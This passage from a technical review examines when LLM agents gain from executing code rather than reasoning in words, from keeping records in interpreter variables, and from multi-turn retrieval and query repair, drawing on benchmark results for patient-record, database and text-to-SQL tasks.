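where Σ (the covariance matrix) measures how much the surface details vary. If prose has the same core as code and its wording only adds random variation, the last term can never be smaller for prose, so code is at least as good. The proof is sound, but it assumes that prose adds nothing useful, which is the very point in dispute. It also covers only linear predictors, and language models are not linear.

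### Stronger models

The six models in the main experiment were small or already old by 2026. Tong and colleagues also tried two stronger ones on a subset of 350 problems:

| Model | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |

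Executed code scores highest in both rows, but the percentages have different denominators, apparently because the scoring left out answers that the software could not parse. If those answers count as wrong, GPT-5.4 scores 50.0% with executed code, still about 9 points higher than with simulated code.

The result for Claude Opus depends on how missing answers are counted. More than half are missing from both code routes, and if they are counted as wrong, words scores highest at 49.7%, followed by simulated code at 33.1% and executed code at 30.6%. The problems that do have answers may also be the easier ones. This row therefore provides very little evidence about whether execution helps Claude Opus.

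Two coding models have a milder version of the same problem. Qwen3-Coder scores much higher with executed code whether or not its missing answers count as wrong. Grok Code Fast 1 scores 8 points higher with executed code, but 2 points lower if its missing answers count as wrong.

For problems of a fixed size, the formula predicts a smaller gain for stronger models, because a model that makes fewer slips has a lower e_C. But in the main experiment, the advantage of execution grew as the problems got harder, with longer numbers and larger tables. A patient's record or a company's database can always grow beyond what a model can reliably work through in words.

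### From puzzles to data questions

A puzzle states everything the solver needs, including the numbers and the rule. A question about a database usually leaves some of this out, and the model has to fill the gaps before any calculation can start. It helps to separate execution, which a program does exactly, from interpretation, which the model has to get right first:

| Operation | Execution | Interpretation |
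|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keep the records that meet a condition | Which field holds the drug's name, and how the hospital spells it |
| Sort | Put the hospital stays in order of date | Whether an outpatient visit is a stay |
| Count | Count the records that are left | Whether to count prescriptions, doses given or different drugs |
| Date arithmetic | Find the date one year before another | Whether "since last year" starts 12 months ago or on January 1 |
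| Join | Match the identifiers in two sets of records | Which link leads from a prescription to its drug |

One task from 2022 shows how the work is split between the model and Python. The model had to count the vegetables in a list that also included chairs, tables and fridges. It first wrote down the vegetables with their quantities, which required knowing that a cauliflower is a vegetable and a fridge is not. Python then added up the quantities. If the model had mistakenly included the fridges, Python would have added them too.

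The famotidine error that Lee and colleagues describe, in which the agent's program looked for the drug's name in the wrong field, is the equivalent on a patient record. A program with the same mistake could look like this:

```
count = 0
for rx in prescriptions:
    drug = rx.get("medicationCodeableConcept", {}).get("text", "")
    if rx["encounter"]["reference"] == last_stay and "famotidine" in drug.lower():
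        count += 1
print(count)
```

The field is missing from all 77 prescriptions. In this version, the two `.get` calls return an empty value for each one, so the program checks 77 empty names and prints 0 instead of 1.

Python ran the program correctly, and a model that simulated it perfectly would also have answered 0. In the formula, this is a "not C" case, where only a rescue can give the right answer. Here, the model would have had to notice that none of the prescriptions had a readable name.

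If the program had used `rx["medicationCodeableConcept"]` instead of the first `.get` call, Python would have stopped with an error at the first prescription, which is a much clearer warning than a plausible zero. But reading the right field would not have been enough, because the agent had not fetched the Medication documents that name the drugs.

Even in the puzzles, about 70% of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified were programs that ran to the end and returned a wrong answer without reporting an error. Another 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% ran out of time. *Beyond Linearization* (2026) lists similar risks for tables: a program can use the wrong column or filter, or filter too early and discard information that it needs later. Pattern searches in free text can also fail without reporting an error when the wording varies.

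Data questions therefore won't necessarily show the same 31-point gain. When a question requires counting across thousands of lab results, much of the difficulty is in carrying out the computation, so the gain could be as large or larger. On medication questions, where 2025 agents usually failed to connect prescriptions with drug names, code added less than 10 points.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on databases with recent models. It uses imitations of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner, each backed by a database of 18,000 to 30,000 rows. Agents could access the database only through the product's own search and editing tools. For example, an agent might have to find all the unavailable songs among a user's favorites and add them to a playlist. The agent succeeded only if the final database matched the expected one exactly.

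Eleven models attempted the 323 tasks with and without a code interpreter, all at their highest reasoning setting. Code helped every model, raising the average success rate from 54.6% to 63.9%. Grok 4.5 gained the least (3 percentage points) and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most (20).

The researchers labeled each task by what it required, which allows a rough comparison between execution and interpretation:

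| Requirement | Without code | With code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on several conditions | 51.9% | 62.6% | 10.6 |
| Collect all the relevant data | 53.6% | 63.7% | 10.1 |
| Count, rank or calculate | 52.9% | 62.3% | 9.5 |
| Carry a change through linked records | 60.1% | 68.9% | 8.8 |
| Use earlier results in later steps | 54.1% | 62.8% | 8.7 |
| Judge exact limits and thresholds | 57.4% | 64.9% | 7.6 |

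Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps more with computation than with reasoning. The order of the rows fits that, but the largest and smallest gains are only 3 points apart. Most tasks carry two or three labels, so many tasks count in more than one row, which would blur any real difference. The row with the smallest gain also includes comparing a number with a limit, which a program does exactly.

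The programs could also call the search tools, so part of the improvement came from fetching data more thoroughly rather than calculating better. The benchmark also somewhat favors code, because a model using code and SQL wrote the tasks, and Zheng and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three strong models could reproduce with the same tools. The experiment is good evidence that an interpreter still helps recent models on databases, but it doesn't show clearly which part of the work the interpreter helps with.

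### When to reason in words

If code helps with some questions and hurts on others, the agent needs a way to choose. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, studied this choice with six models of 2024 and earlier on 14 tasks, all of which a program can solve in principle. No method was best on every task. These are some of GPT-4o's success rates, in percent:

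| Task | Told to use words | Told to use code | Free to choose, with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 38 | 100 | 84 |
| Math problems with large numbers | 80 | 82 | 79 |
| Work out an order from clues | 91 | 79 | 82 |
| Work out a date from a description | 88 | 64 | 76 |
| Combine given numbers to make 24 | 23 | 5 | 18 |

The result on the date task seems to contradict the idea that programs are good at date arithmetic. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found the opposite result on a task of the same name, where Codex scored 76.2% with programs and 64.8% in words. But much of the difficulty lies in working out which date the description refers to, and the calculation is usually short. GPT-4o was much better than Codex at working this out in words. It also had to write its programs without the worked examples that Codex received, which may explain why its score with code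 was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the strict format of code limits the model's reasoning.

The number game shows that a model told to use code may not write a program that does the necessary search. The reliable way to solve the game is with a program that tries every combination, but GPT-4o often wrote its verbal reasoning as code that checked only a few guesses. With a longer set of instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, it scored 88%.

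When GPT-4o could choose between words and code, it multiplied small numbers in words and large ones with code, and got both right. It made mistakes on medium-length numbers, which it still multiplied in words. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at shorter lengths and got every multiplication right. An agent that counts records could fail in the same way if a list looks short enough to count by reading but isn't.

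Asking the models to rate their own chances with each method did not solve this. Chen and colleagues scored every method as a percentage of the best result on each task. Following the models' own ratings averaged 69.4 across the six models, below always using words (73.9) or always using code (77.2). The best method, at 79.5, had the model answer both ways and then combine the answers, but this took more tokens and time.

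Newer reasoning models, which train on long chains of thought, can have trouble with the choice too. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, offered a Python interpreter to three Qwen3 models on a set of competition math problems:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool on offer | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
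| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

The two reasoning models almost never used Python, yet their accuracy fell by 4 and 8 points. The change in the prompt, rather than the interpreter, must have disturbed their reasoning. A team that tests an interpreter should therefore check how often the model calls it before concluding that code doesn't help.

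Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by having the two reasoning models learn from a larger model that used Python in many short steps, and then rewarding them for correct answers. Afterward, the smaller of the two solved 58.5% of the problems without Python and 71.3% with it. The other solved 71.0% without Python and 82.5% with it.

At first, the smaller model was trained only on examples that used the tool, and its accuracy without Python dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%. It had picked up the habit of writing programs in its reasoning and kept doing so when it had no way to run them. It made up their output and often ran out of space before it reached an answer.

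The trained models used Python mainly for purposes other than plain calculation. In the solutions that Cheng and colleagues classified, the larger model more often used it to explore, for example by computing a few small cases to find a pattern. The timing of the code also matters, as one counting problem shows. The untrained version of the larger model reasoned in words to 75.625, which is impossible because a count must be a whole number. It then called Python once, at the end, with a program that made the same wrong assumption and rounded the result down to 75, which hid the error. The trained model ran small calculations along the way and reached the correct answer, 88.

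A model that sees its program's output can also correct its interpretation. With the famotidine question, printing a single prescription before writing the count would have shown that the drug's name was somewhere else. The three-route experiment could not detect this benefit because Tong and colleagues ran each program once and never showed the model the output, so their result covers only the benefit of exact execution.

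More reasoning can help more than running code when the hard part of a task is finding the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on puzzles that ask for the rule behind a few colored grids. A higher reasoning setting improved the results more than Python did when the grids were given as text, but Python helped substantially when they were given as images, probably because the model could use it to process the image.

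The strong models of 2026 seem to judge fairly well when to use code on databases. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the tasks on which a model never used code were mostly easy, and access to code barely changed its success rate on them. The tasks on which it always used code were the most demanding, and access to code greatly improved its success rate on those.

For smaller models, a system can compare answers instead of trusting the model's choice. *MATA* (Hyeon, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer a question about a table once in words and once with a program, in either Python or SQL. If the two answers differ, the system also tries whichever of Python or SQL it hasn't used; if they agree, it skips that step. A small separate model then scores the candidate answers, and the main model judges them only if none scores high enough.

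On one benchmark, this raised the share of exactly correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 86%, from 64% with the best existing method. An older system that combines words with SQL did slightly better with GPT-4o (95% compared with 90%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (97% compared with 95%). Agreement between the answers in words and code also doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because the model can misunderstand the question in the same way each time.

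## Keeping data outside the model's context

Besides calculating exactly, an interpreter can process records that the model never reads. The harness stores the fetched records in the interpreter's memory as a variable, and the model writes code that refers to the variable by name. Only what the code prints goes into the prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a patient has 5,000 lab results of 300 tokens each, and a doctor asks how many potassium readings were above 5.0. (The numbers and field names are invented.) Placing every result in the prompt would take 5,000 × 300 = 1,500,000 tokens. Instead, the harness loads the results into a variable named `records`, and the model writes:

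```
high = [r for r in records
        if r["test"] == "potassium" and r["value"] > 5.0]
print(len(high))
print(high[:3])
```

The program outputs the count and three of the matching records, which let the model check that it found the right kind of result. If the count takes 5 tokens, the three records 900 and the program 95, the prompt grows by 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.5 million if it included every result. With 50,000 results, including them all would take ten times as many tokens, while the program and its output would stay about the same length.

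The difference builds up over several turns, because each new prompt includes the earlier ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, express the length of the context after T turns as

context = starting prompt + Σ (action + output)

where the sum runs over the turns. When the model calls a tool directly, the output is everything the tool returns. When a program holds the result in a variable, the output is only what the program prints.

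Keeping data outside the model's context doesn't improve recall, since the program can count only the records the agent fetched. But it makes low precision much less harmful, because irrelevant records in a variable take up no room in the prompt.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs code after retrieval, as the 2025 patient-record agents with code did. Knorr and colleagues kept this arrangement in their own harness. They prompted the model to print a sample when unsure how a type of record was laid out, and to base every claim on printed output or a computation. Their retriever also followed links from prescriptions to the documents that name the drugs, a step the 2025 agents usually missed. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 77% of the questions correctly. Most of the gain came from training, since untrained models did far worse in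 the same harness.

The model can also write a program that calls tools, an approach known as programmatic tool calling. For example, a single program could fetch records for 20 patients in a loop and combine them. At each tool call, the program pauses, the harness runs the tool, and the result goes back to the program instead of the model.

The third arrangement lets the program call more model instances on parts of the data, which is useful when the records contain free text. A program can't judge whether a doctor's note describes a fall, but it can send the notes to a second model in batches and tally the replies.

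### Actions written in Python

Much of this work goes back to *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Agents at the time usually made one tool call per action, written in JSON (a text format with named fields) or in fixed phrases. In the paper's system, CodeAct, every action is Python code, so one action can call several tools, repeat a call for each item in a list, and keep the results in variables.

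They first gave 17 models tasks that needed a single tool call, so loops and variables were no help. Python was the best format for 8 of the models. They then wrote 82 harder tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, most of which needed several tools. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
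| GPT-4 (0613) | 67.1 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Python did best, or tied for best, with 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model solved 61 tasks with Python and 44 with text, and needed 5.5 turns on average instead of 7.7.

The turn limit may explain part of the gap, because an agent failed if it had no correct answer after ten turns, which penalizes formats that need more turns. Python could also do arithmetic, which the other formats left to the model. Wang and colleagues' results support writing actions in code, but they don't show how much the variables contributed, because the amount of data that entered the prompt was not reported.

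### Token savings and accuracy gains

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* presented programmatic tool calling as a product feature. Its example asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With direct calls, the model requests each person's expenses, reads more than 2,000 items and adds them up. With a program, it reads only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent. The post estimates that this cuts the expense data in the prompt from 200 KB to 1 KB. (It also gives the raw data as "50 KB+", so the ratio is only illustrative.)

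Anthropic has since published several measurements. *Programmatic tool calling*, the feature's documentation, covers two agent benchmarks, and *Aumentare la precisione e l'efficacia delle ricerche sul web* (2026) covers web searches in which the model filters the results with code before reading them.

| Test | Tokens or cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens | Not given |
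| Internal knowledge retrieval | Not given | 25.6% to 28.5% |
| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer input tokens | No change |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | About 8% higher cost | No change |
| Web search, two models on two benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens on average | About 11 points higher on average |

The project-management agent processed more than a third less text and was no more accurate. Using fewer tokens therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, at least when the model could already handle the longer prompt. Web search improved most, probably because web pages contain so much irrelevant text. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find online, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

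Using fewer input tokens doesn't always lower the bill. In the web tests, total tokens weighted by price fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6, presumably because writing the filters uses output tokens, which cost more. The customer-service tasks needed only one or two calls per turn, so a program had little to combine or filter and just added overhead. The company ran all of these tests itself and gives few details about how.

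Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but in the descriptions of tools, not the data they return. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. An agent connected to many servers would normally load every description at the start, whereas one that writes code can open only those it needs.

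The post gives the example of a 10,000-row spreadsheet from which the model sees only five rows, but it reports no accuracy test. It also describes a privacy benefit, since names and phone numbers can pass between systems through the program without entering the prompt, provided the program doesn't print them. For a hospital, this privacy benefit could matter as much as the token savings.

### The same tasks with more data

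Li and colleagues tested how performance changes as the data grows. They generated tasks that combine a database with a folder of files, then made four versions of each with the same instructions, tools and underlying logic but increasingly large databases, from 99 KB to 711 KB on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong model with downloadable weights, made eight attempts at each task. The table gives its pass@8 score, the estimated chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

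| Average database size | Direct tool calls | Programs that call the tools |
|---|---|---|
| 99 KB | 0.95 | Above 0.90 |
| 173 KB | 0.88 | Above 0.90 |
| 335 KB | 0.65 | Above 0.90 |
| 711 KB | 0.42 | Above 0.90 |

The choice of tasks favors programs. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to suit loops and branches. They also kept only those that the same model had solved with programs at least once in eight attempts at every size, so a high score in the right-hand column was almost certain. The decline in the left-hand column is more informative, because they did not select tasks based on success with direct calls.

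They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to use direct calls and tested it with both interfaces. On LOCA-bench, which has large amounts of data, switching to programs raised its score from 9.0% to 20.7%. On MCP-Atlas, a general test of tool use, the score barely changed, from 29.7% to 29.0%. This fits the idea that programs help most when a lot of data must be kept out of the prompt.

Training on programs gave better results than training on direct calls, with 38.3% on LOCA-bench and 45.6% on MCP-Atlas. The model trained on programs was also better at direct calls, scoring 13.9% and 41.6%, so some of what it learned must be useful even when every tool result enters the prompt.

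The token savings in practice were much smaller than in the worked example, evidently because agents print much more than a count and three records. During training, tool results added about 30,000 tokens per task to the prompt with direct calls and just under 20,000 with programs.

### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) takes the third arrangement furthest. Its harness stores the whole input as a variable and gives the main model only the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and send the pieces to other model instances. The code saves their replies in other variables, so it can make hundreds of calls without filling the main model's context.

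The main experiment used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. It covered questions about software projects (CodeQA), questions across 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and two tasks in which almost every entry matters. In OOLONG, the model must sort short questions by what they ask about and then compare or count the groups. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

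| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 reads the input | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input in the prompt, with code and calls to other models | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Input in a variable, with code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input in a variable, with code and calls to other models | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

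The first two columns mainly show the limit of GPT-5's context window, which holds 272,000 tokens. The OOLONG inputs fit inside it. On these inputs, moving the input to a variable without calls to other models lowered the score from 44 to 36, a difference of four tasks out of 50. The code could search for keywords but could not process the meaning of the questions. Adding calls to other models raised the score to 56.

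For structured data, this suggests that plain code can filter on dates, codes and amounts, but free-text fields need a model to read them. Table question-answering systems that combine SQL with a model's judgment divide the work similarly.

Having other models read the data also uses tokens. An OOLONG task cost $0.43 on average with a recursive model and $0.14 when GPT-5 read the input directly. The recursive model was cheaper on BrowseComp-Plus, where its program could skip most of the documents. It cost $0.99 per question, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read everything.

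### Values the model never sees

When the data stays in a variable, the model sees only what its code prints, so it may miss oddities, such as a test with two names, that it might have noticed by reading every record.

Suppose that one in ten of the patient's 5,000 results is a potassium reading under the name "K+". The program above skips these, so its count may be far too low. The three records it prints give no warning, because they come from the matches and will all look right. Printing three records at random from the full set would help a little, but the chance that all three miss the other name is about 0.9³, or 73%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the model would have to print 29 records, or 8,700 tokens. A better check is to print each test name once, with the number of records that use it:

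```
from collections import Counter
print(Counter(r["test"] for r in records))
```

This usually takes far fewer tokens and shows every name, including rare ones.

The November 2025 blog post *Recursive Language Models + Code Execution* shows this kind of mistake in an agent's program. The agent was looking for papers by several authors. Its program kept a paper only if a text pattern found a list of names after a word such as "by" or "author", so it would have silently dropped any paper that listed its authors in another format. The program also accepted any paper that mentioned a year from 2011 to 2015, even if that was the year of a cited work.

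Tool errors can go unnoticed in the same way. Some servers return an error message as if it were an ordinary result, and the program treats the message as data. A model that read the message directly would probably have recognized it as an error. When Li and colleagues turned off the harness's detection of server errors, their 14-billion-parameter model's score on LOCA-bench fell from 38.3% to 34.5%.

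One remedy is to let the model look at intermediate results before it writes the rest of the program. *I-PTC* (2026) notes that a model often commits to a whole program before it has seen any tool output, and may have to start again if it guessed the format wrong. The paper's system lets the agent run part of a program, inspect the saved variables and continue. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the instructions forbid the model to answer on its first turn without inspecting the data. The harness also cuts off each output at 20,000 characters, enough for roughly twenty of the invented lab results.

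Running a model's code also takes a secure environment with resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

### Errors in weaker models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON tool calls with Python programs on 309 tasks and 14 models. Eleven models did at least as well with programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. But GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. These three models wrote line breaks as the two characters `\n` instead of starting a new line, so any program longer than one line failed with a syntax error.

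Patel and colleagues conclude that success with programs depends on which generation a model belongs to. That fits most of their results, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had a problem that the smaller GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, didn't. A team should therefore test the exact model it plans to use.

The tools in this experiment only repeated the arguments they received, so the experiment tested whether models can write the calls, not whether keeping data out of the prompt helps. It did show that program loops can help when a task needs many calls. On tasks with 100 separate lookups, Claude Sonnet 5 never made all the calls in JSON but always did with a program. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 even in JSON.

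Small models may need training before they benefit from writing programs. Without it, Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% on MCP-Atlas when it had to write programs, down from 12.4%. Training on programs reduced its runtime errors from 6.4 to 3.6 per task.

Calling further models can multiply such errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5. It scored 48% on OOLONG when its programs could call ordinary models and 26% when those models could also write programs and call other models, while GPT-5's score barely changed.

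### Separating the two benefits

None of these experiments shows how much of the gain comes from a shorter prompt and how much from exact calculation. Zhang and colleagues came closest by testing coding agents with the input either in the prompt or in a file. On OOLONG, moving the input to a file raised GPT-5's score from 32% to 52% in OpenCode and Claude Opus 4.1's from 40% to 48% in Claude Code, but lowered Qwen3-Coder's from 36% to 24% in OpenCode.

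However, moving the input to a file both shortens the prompt and lets the agent's programs work on the data, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the input is only in the prompt, a program can't reach it unless the model copies it out. The 2025 patient-record comparison has the same problem, because adding code gave the agents both exact calculation and a way to process records that didn't fit in the context window. The three-route experiment on puzzles isolated exact calculation but didn't vary where the data was.

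A test that separates the benefits would need four conditions, with the same questions and with records that fit in the context window:

| In the prompt | In the interpreter | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| All the records | Nothing | |
| All the records | All the records | The benefit of running code on the data |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | All the records | The cost of not seeing the records |
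| Neither records nor filler | All the records | The benefit of a shorter prompt |

The third condition is necessary because removing the records from the prompt has two opposite effects. The model has less text to process, but it also has less information about the data when it writes its program. Without the filler, these effects could cancel out and make it seem that the data's location doesn't matter. Repeating the test with larger sets of records would show at what size the benefit of a shorter prompt begins to outweigh the loss of information.

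## What repeated turns add and what they cost

An interpreter can only process records that the agent has fetched, and the agent often can't tell which records it needs until it has seen others. In a multi-turn loop, the model can fetch some records, look at them and decide what to do next. Each extra turn uses time and tokens, though, and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

### The reason-and-act loop

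The usual loop comes from ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. One turn works like this:

1. The model reads the question and the history of earlier turns.
2. It writes a little reasoning, such as "I need to know which hospital stay came first."
3. It writes a tool call.
4. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, or an error message, to the history.

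The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit. Because every prompt includes the earlier turns, the reading adds up quickly. If the starting prompt has p tokens and each turn adds d tokens, then over T turns the model reads

total tokens = Tp + d × T(T − 1)/2

Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens (p) and each turn adds 3,000 (d). The model reads 15,000 tokens over 3 turns, 57,000 over 6 and 222,000 over 12, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of tokens read. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill grows more slowly. But the twelfth prompt would still have 35,000 tokens, too many for the 32,000-token context window used in the 2025 patient-record comparison.

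### Fetching records in sequence

One question in that comparison was whether a patient had an "ultrasonography of superior vena cava, guidance" during their first hospital visit. Lee and colleagues describe a single-turn agent that fetched the patient's Encounters and correctly identified the first visit. The procedure was recorded in a Procedure document linked to that visit, but the agent had already used its only retrieval call. It answered that it could not find the procedure, although the correct answer was yes.

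In a loop, the agent could have noted the ID of the first visit, fetched the Procedures, and looked for one with the right name and a link to that visit. For o4-mini without code execution, moving from a single turn to a loop raised recall on Procedure questions from 0.70 to 0.97.

A single FHIR search can also answer this question without a loop, if the server supports the `_revinclude` option, which returns Encounters together with the Procedures that link to them. But the model has to know in advance how the two types are linked, while a loop lets it work this out one step at a time.

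A chain of retrievals fails if its first step fails. Cuturrufo and colleagues, for example, asked an agent to find a simulated patient's latest completed visit and then search the records linked to it. FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so a search for "completed", which is not a valid status, cannot find the right visit. When the researchers explained this to GPT-5.6 Luna, its success rate, which also required citing exactly the right records, rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. The model could make several searches with or without the explanation, so having more turns did not ensure that it would discover the right status by itself.

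### Inspecting the data before filtering

An agent can also use a turn to find out how a data store records something, such as which code a hospital uses for breathing rates.

In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) gave a text-to-SQL agent three tools for this kind of inspection. One runs a query and returns its rows or an error message. Another searches the stored values, so the model can match a name in the question to its exact spelling in the database. The third summarizes a column, including its type, range and sample values, which can show whether a percentage is stored as 45 or 0.45. The agent drafts and runs a query first, and uses the other two tools only if something looks wrong.

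Knorr and colleagues give an example in which an agent working on patient records combines inspection with a chain of retrievals. The agent fetched all of a patient's prescriptions, kept the intravenous ones and sorted them. It then found the right prescription and followed its link to the Medication document, which named the drug.

### Repairing a failed query

Extra turns also let a model fix a query or program that has failed. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, studied this with Cypher, the graph query language. In one of their examples, the model used YEAR(), a function that exists in SQL but not in Cypher. The database rejected the query, and the model replaced the function with the Cypher equivalent. In another, the query ran but found no articles about "new energy technologies" because the filter was case-sensitive, so the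 model rewrote the filter to ignore case.

One system checks each query by running it. If the query returns at least one row, the loop stops, so a query that works the first time needs only one model call. If the query fails or returns no rows, the model tries again with advice on what to change.

One study tested a system that retries queries in a loop, running six models on 2,471 questions each. The first query failed or returned nothing in 1,917 cases, about 13% of the total, and the loop eventually got a result in 1,799 of them. A result counted if it contained anything, even if it was wrong. The rate of exact matches with the reference results was only 0.5% higher than in separate single-pass runs.

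The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which accounted for 1,128 of the failures, suggest that many of these queries didn't need repair. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of a query's results matched the reference, the model scored 0.44 with the loop and 0.40 in an ordinary single-pass run. The loop looks much more useful if every query that entered it is counted as zero, because the score without repairs is then only 0.24. Either the loop's first drafts were worse than ordinary queries, or many of the queries it "repaired" would already have earned a partial score.

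A correct query can return nothing because no records match. This system would treat that as a failure and prompt the model to loosen the query, for example by dropping a restrictive condition. The benchmark's overlap score gives a full score to a query that returns something when the correct result is empty. On the patient-record benchmark, where many questions have no matching records, such a loop could turn many correct answers into wrong ones.

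### One attempt or several

A loop uses more model calls than a single pass, so a fair comparison should give the method without a loop the same number of calls. That method could use them to make several independent attempts and choose among the results. *Rethinking Agentic Workflows* (2025) includes a text-to-SQL system that makes five attempts and takes a majority vote.

Prokopiou and colleagues found that quality fell by 10% to 11% when they used the same budget of calls for up to three parallel attempts instead of repairs. In the repair loop, a model checked the schema and wrote detailed advice. When they replaced this advice with the database's raw error message, the rate of exact matches fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. They conclude that the benefit comes from noticing a failure and trying again, and that elaborate feedback adds little. A team building such a loop could therefore start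 with plain error messages.

The gain per call depended on how often the first query failed. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged about 2.5 calls per question and raised its overlap score by 3.3 points compared with a single pass, or roughly 2 points per extra call. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 1.1 calls and gained 0.8 points. That is about 8 points per extra call, but the estimate is very rough because only 63 of Claude's queries failed and the average number of calls is rounded.

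SQL agents also finish most questions in few turns. In *MARS-SQL* (2025), a trained agent that could take up to five turns finished 1,116 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions in one turn. It averaged fewer than two turns at every difficulty level, which was fewer than before training. A higher turn limit can therefore help only with the remaining 27%.

Kakkar and colleagues trained Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to use their three tools over up to eight turns. It scored 74.32% on the same BIRD questions. Running the whole loop several times and choosing the most common result raised the score only to 74.77%, or about seven more correct answers, so independent attempts added very little once the agent could check and repair its own queries.

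Some of the benefit of extra turns can carry over to a single turn. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trained models to fix their SQL over several turns with feedback, then tested them on a single attempt without feedback. The models made fewer structural errors than before training, apparently because they had learned to avoid mistakes they previously had to repair.

Agents can also use turns to ask the user questions, but this is much harder to do well. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) combines ambiguous requests with follow-up questions. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another. Newer models may do considerably better.

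### More records without more answers

In the 2025 comparison, o4-mini's loop without code raised recall but not correctness, and the breakdown by record type shows why. The table compares that loop with the single pass without code, using counts inferred from the published rates.

| Resource needed | Additional questions with every needed record | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | +229 | −15 |
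| Medication or MedicationRequest | +93 | 0 |
| Procedure | +29 | +28 |
| Condition | +21 | +19 |
| Location | +7 | +7 |
| Encounter | +1 | +4 |
| Patient | 0 | 0 |
| None | Not applicable | −94 |

The loop retrieved every needed record for 380 more questions. For 322 of these (about 85%), the records were observations or medications, and the model could hardly ever answer correctly by reading them. On Procedure, Condition and Location questions, almost every gain in recall came with a gain in correct answers.

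Code let agents make use of the extra observations that the loop retrieved. Among agents with code, the loop retrieved every needed record for about 250 more observation questions than the single pass and answered about 196 more correctly.

Lee and colleagues blame the structure of FHIR as well as irrelevant records. They argue that models struggle to interpret FHIR's nested, linked documents without code. Their experiment tested whether adding code helps, but not why, so their claim about structure is an inference.

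The breakdown suggests that structure is not the main obstacle, since Conditions and Procedures are also nested documents, and in the loop o4-mini answered most of those questions correctly without code. The amount of text better explains the difficulty of the observation questions, though following links from prescriptions to drug names is clearly a structural problem. Running the same agents with a larger context window, or with the records flattened into simple tables, would help separate the two effects.

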